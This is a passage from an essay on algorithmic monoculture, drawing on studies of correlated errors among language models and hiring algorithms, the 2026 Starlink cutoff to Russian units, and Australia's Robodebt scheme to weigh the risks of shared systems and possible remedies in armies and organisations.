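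These results are less reassuring for armies, because an army guaranteed only half of the best possible outcome could still lose a war. The bound also assumes that firms will drop the shared algorithm when another source would serve them better, but a battalion usually has to use the system its army bought.

Evidence from real hiring suggests that decisions become more alike when employers use the same vendor's algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million applicants whom one vendor's algorithms screened for 156 employers. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. The researchers estimated that applicants would need to apply for 25 jobs to bring their risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.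 In an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejections followed the pattern expected if employers decided independently.

The two studies covered different jobs and countries, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Most employers using the vendor had their own models, but applicants played the same set of computer games for every employer, and the vendor reused the results for up to 330 days. Shared data can therefore make decisions correlated even when the models differ.

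### How alike language models' mistakes are

An army or company that buys language models from several developers may still end up with models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

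They also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. When each employer ranked résumés with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be about 0.3 percent. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and the random rankings don't take suitability into account.

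Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgment a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k models, the number of effectively independent votes is

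k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ],

which has the same term in brackets as the variance formula. For these nine models it comes to 2.18. However many more models with the same correlation joined the panel, it could never exceed about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent, so adding the other eight models barely improved accuracy.

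Other measurements also suggest this effect, though its size varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models judging the quality of answers provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made numerical estimates, two models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme answers. Asking one model many times averages out its random variation but not its bias on a particular question, and other models tended to share that bias.

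Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that such estimates depend on what the analyst counts as independent. If some questions are hard, many models will miss them without copying one another. Jo found that estimates of monoculture could almost disappear under different assumptions. Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall in accuracy. But the questions that are hard for people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

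Jo's objection matters most for choosing a remedy. A different kind of model might help if models fail together because they resemble one another, but it probably won't if they fail together because the question is hard. An army that relies on them is equally exposed to simultaneous failures in either case, since the variance formula uses the correlation and not its cause.

None of these studies tested military decisions, and stronger models have since replaced most of those that Kohli used. Better models may share more of their remaining errors, as Kim and colleagues found, but they also make fewer errors. If the error rate of 100 units falls from 5 to 1 percent while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the standard deviation of the number of failures still drops from 12.1 to 7.7. A better model can therefore be safer, with fewer failures on average and less variation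 in their number, even though a larger share of its failures come in clusters.

### The Starlink cutoff

In February 2026, thousands of Russian units' communication links failed at once when SpaceX, at the Ukrainian government's request, shut off their terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Russian forces in Ukraine had been using the smuggled and stolen terminals to fly drones and connect front-line troops with distant headquarters.

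Some of the assault troops depended on the link to find their way. Distant commanders often guided newly mobilized soldiers who didn't know the terrain across no-man's-land, one kilometer at a time, the journalist David Axe wrote in a commentary for CEPA, a research center in Washington. The soldiers connected a camera to a Starlink terminal so the commander could see what was ahead. One Russian cavalry team strapped the equipment to a horse.

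Without the link, assault groups got lost. Near the town of Huliaipole, a single unarmored truck carrying most of a platoon drove into the path of a Ukrainian counterattack, and as many as 15 of the soldiers died. Headquarters lost contact with forward units, and many Russian drones couldn't fly. The Ukrainians quickly formed brigade-sized battlegroups and attacked in the southeast, where a Russian army of four front-line regiments had been advancing as recently as December. In three weeks they pushed it back and cleared perhaps hundreds of square kilometers.

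Ukrainian intelligence, Western analysts and American lawmakers had documented Russia's dependence on Starlink for years, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* (2026). Russia's fallback, a commercial network called Yamal, had four working satellites, compared with Starlink's more than 10,000, and could not cover the front or handle drone video.

Russian units lost Starlink just after the Kremlin had cut off military access to Telegram, a messaging app that many soldiers used to share information along the front. They were therefore without both their main link and an obvious substitute, which makes it hard to say how much damage losing Starlink alone would have done. This doesn't weaken the broader point about correlated failures, because the Telegram block was also one central decision that affected many units.

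The Ukrainian attack was another cause, because soldiers who are lost do not give up ground unless someone forces them off it. Since Ukraine had asked for the cutoff, its commanders had reason to be ready when it came, although it isn't clear how much of the attack they planned in advance. An accidental outage of the same length might have harmed the Russians much less. An enemy who knows what an army's units all depend on can wait for it to fail, or make it fail, and attack while all of them are weakened.

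The grounded drones are also weak evidence against centralization. An army that delegated every decision to its sergeants couldn't have flown its drones either if they depended on the same satellites. The lost assault groups are better evidence, because they lacked directions that an experienced squad would have known from memory. Russian regimental staff quoted by CSIS said there was effectively no command at company level, so junior leaders probably had little practice at taking over.

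Even here, centralization may have been partly a response to poor training. Commanders guided these soldiers because the soldiers couldn't find their own way. Starlink let Russia send such men into an attack, and the cutoff showed how little they could do alone. Comparing experienced and new troops who lost the link on the same day would help separate the effects of centralization from those of poor training. So would comparing regiments that lost only Starlink with those that also lost Telegram. Axe's account, written about three weeks after the cutoff, gives examples but makes neither comparison.

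The Russian army also survived the cutoff. The ground Ukraine cleared was less than 0.1 percent of the country. Dug-in defenders, minefields and artillery can slow an attack without a satellite link, so a failure that hits every unit's communications can still leave much of an army's strength intact.

### Robodebt

Shared rules can repeat an error even when every connection works. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government program that became known as Robodebt used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year.

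Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, so the averaging rule could be badly wrong for anyone whose earnings varied. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost the job was entitled to benefits in the second half. The rule treated this person as having earned A$1,000 in every two-week period, including those with no income, and could produce a debt the person didn't owe.

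Staff had used averaging before, but they had also checked cases themselves and contacted employers for pay records. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People now had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with pay slips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that the program had been neither fair nor legal.

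One office's rule was enough to correlate the errors, even without machine learning. The software mishandled irregular income for people all over the country, whereas a caseworker who made the same mistake would have harmed only the people whose files they handled.

The cases also varied widely. The rule worked for people with steady incomes, which may have made the program look more accurate than it was. An audit that drew mostly on simple cases could have missed the problem. An audit could similarly miss a flaw in targeting software that works well in open country but fails in every town.

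### Is one large error easier to fix?

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture can make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the results come from one algorithm's ranking instead of the interaction of many. A company whose 100 recruiters each have a different prejudice has to find and correct all 100, while an engineer may be able to correct a bias in a single program everywhere in an afternoon.

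Robodebt supports both sides of this argument. When the government conceded in 2020, it could identify the affected debts and announced refunds for about 470,000 of them, which would have been much harder if thousands of caseworkers had each made their own mistakes. But the correction took years. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings or change the rule for everyone else, and the rulings were not public.

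Being able to correct an error in one place helps an organization only if it looks for errors and acts on what it finds. The harm from a central error is roughly the number of wrong decisions per day multiplied by the days until someone fixes it. Automation can enormously increase the number of wrong decisions per day, so the error has to be fixed proportionally faster to keep the harm the same.

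Another reply is that people's mistakes are correlated too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A hundred managers with the same prejudice do not make a hundred independent judgments. Before the Kabul drone strike, everyone watching the car had heard that it belonged to a bomber, so having several observers gave little protection against error.

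Kohli estimated that panels of people had about four to six effective votes on tasks where the models had about two. This estimate treats the human judges as interchangeable. People who label sentences for researchers also have less in common than officers who attended the same staff college, so an army's human judgments could be more alike than Kohli's figures suggest. A fair comparison would be between the software and the officers it would replace, rather than between the software and 100 perfectly independent minds.

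Correlation can help when a plan needs every unit to succeed. Suppose ten units must all cross a river, and each has a 95 percent chance of succeeding. If their outcomes are independent, the plan works about 60 percent of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, it works 95 percent of the time. A general planning such an attack has good reason to give every unit the same map and orders, even at the risk that the map is wrong. A retailer that can tolerate a few badly stocked shops but not a chain-wide shortage has good reason to keep failures independent.

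Hedden and Raghavan are more concerned that monoculture may stop people from trying new things. In their simulations, people chose between two options of unknown quality and always took the one with the better record so far. They more often failed to identify the better option when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own.

A new drone tactic that works 60 percent of the time has a 16 percent chance of failing in both of its first two trials. If every unit sees those results and follows software that recommends whatever has worked best, the whole army may drop a good tactic. If five groups test it separately, the chance that all five see two failures is about 1 in 10,000. Separate testing also leaves some groups using worse tactics for longer, so an army would want them to share their results eventually.

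### Varied models, independent data and practice

Buying from several vendors is an unreliable remedy for correlated failures, because the vendor poorly predicts whether two models' errors differ. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and changing the instructions barely affected the result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly reports little usable diversity among 20 providers.

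A buyer can instead test which models fail on the same cases. Buyers may have some choice, since research cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows that equally accurate models can make conflicting predictions about the same person. If a buyer could halve the correlation that Kohli measured, nine models would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2, which is better but still modest for nine contracts.

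Variety also has a drawback if it means using worse models. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers did best when they used recent, accurate models, even though these made more similar mistakes than randomly chosen ones. Headquarters could instead combine several good models and send everyone the result. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a shared ranking that averaged many independent estimates did better than both a single shared ranking and separate ones. In an army, though, such a system would make errors rarer but still shared, because every unit would receive the same answer.

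Independent data may reduce errors more than another model would. Suppose a database wrongly lists 2 percent of civilian buildings as military. A model that uses the database approves those buildings and, through its own errors, 10 percent of the rest, for a total of about 12 percent. If two such models with independent errors must agree, the total falls to 3 percent, and with three it falls to 2.1 percent. Adding more models can't bring it below 2 percent, because they all use the same wrong entries, but a recent photograph or a phone call to someone in the town can help correct those entries.

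The second source has to be independent of the first. Two reports from different agencies may both come from one informant, and a photograph may repeat the database's mistake if the same software labeled both. Independent collection is slow and expensive, so an army would probably reserve it for decisions where an error would do the most harm.

Local computers keep a battalion's AI tools running when a link fails, but battalions that run the same model still share its errors. An organization could reduce that risk by installing updates in a few units first and checking the results before updating the rest. During the trial, some units would have to work with older software than their neighbors.

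Axe recommends backup links and mission command to cope with lost connections. Some Ukrainian drone units have put as many as 15 communication links on a single ground robot. Backups don't help if the same event disables them too, or if separate events disable them at the same time, as when the Russians lost both Starlink and Telegram. Mission command still works when every link fails.

Practice in working without the network could make units' failures much less correlated. Suppose the network fails in 5 percent of operations, and units fail 2 percent of the time when it works. Suppose also that during an outage, 80 percent of units that rely on remote guidance fail, compared with 20 percent of units that have trained to work alone. The outage still affects every unit, but training cuts the correlation between their failures from about 0.52 to 0.05.

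Those percentages are invented, and nobody will know the real ones until units train with the network off. Such exercises take time away from learning to use the software, and units will usually perform worse in them than with the network on. If superiors judge commanders by exercise results, commanders have a reason to keep the network on.
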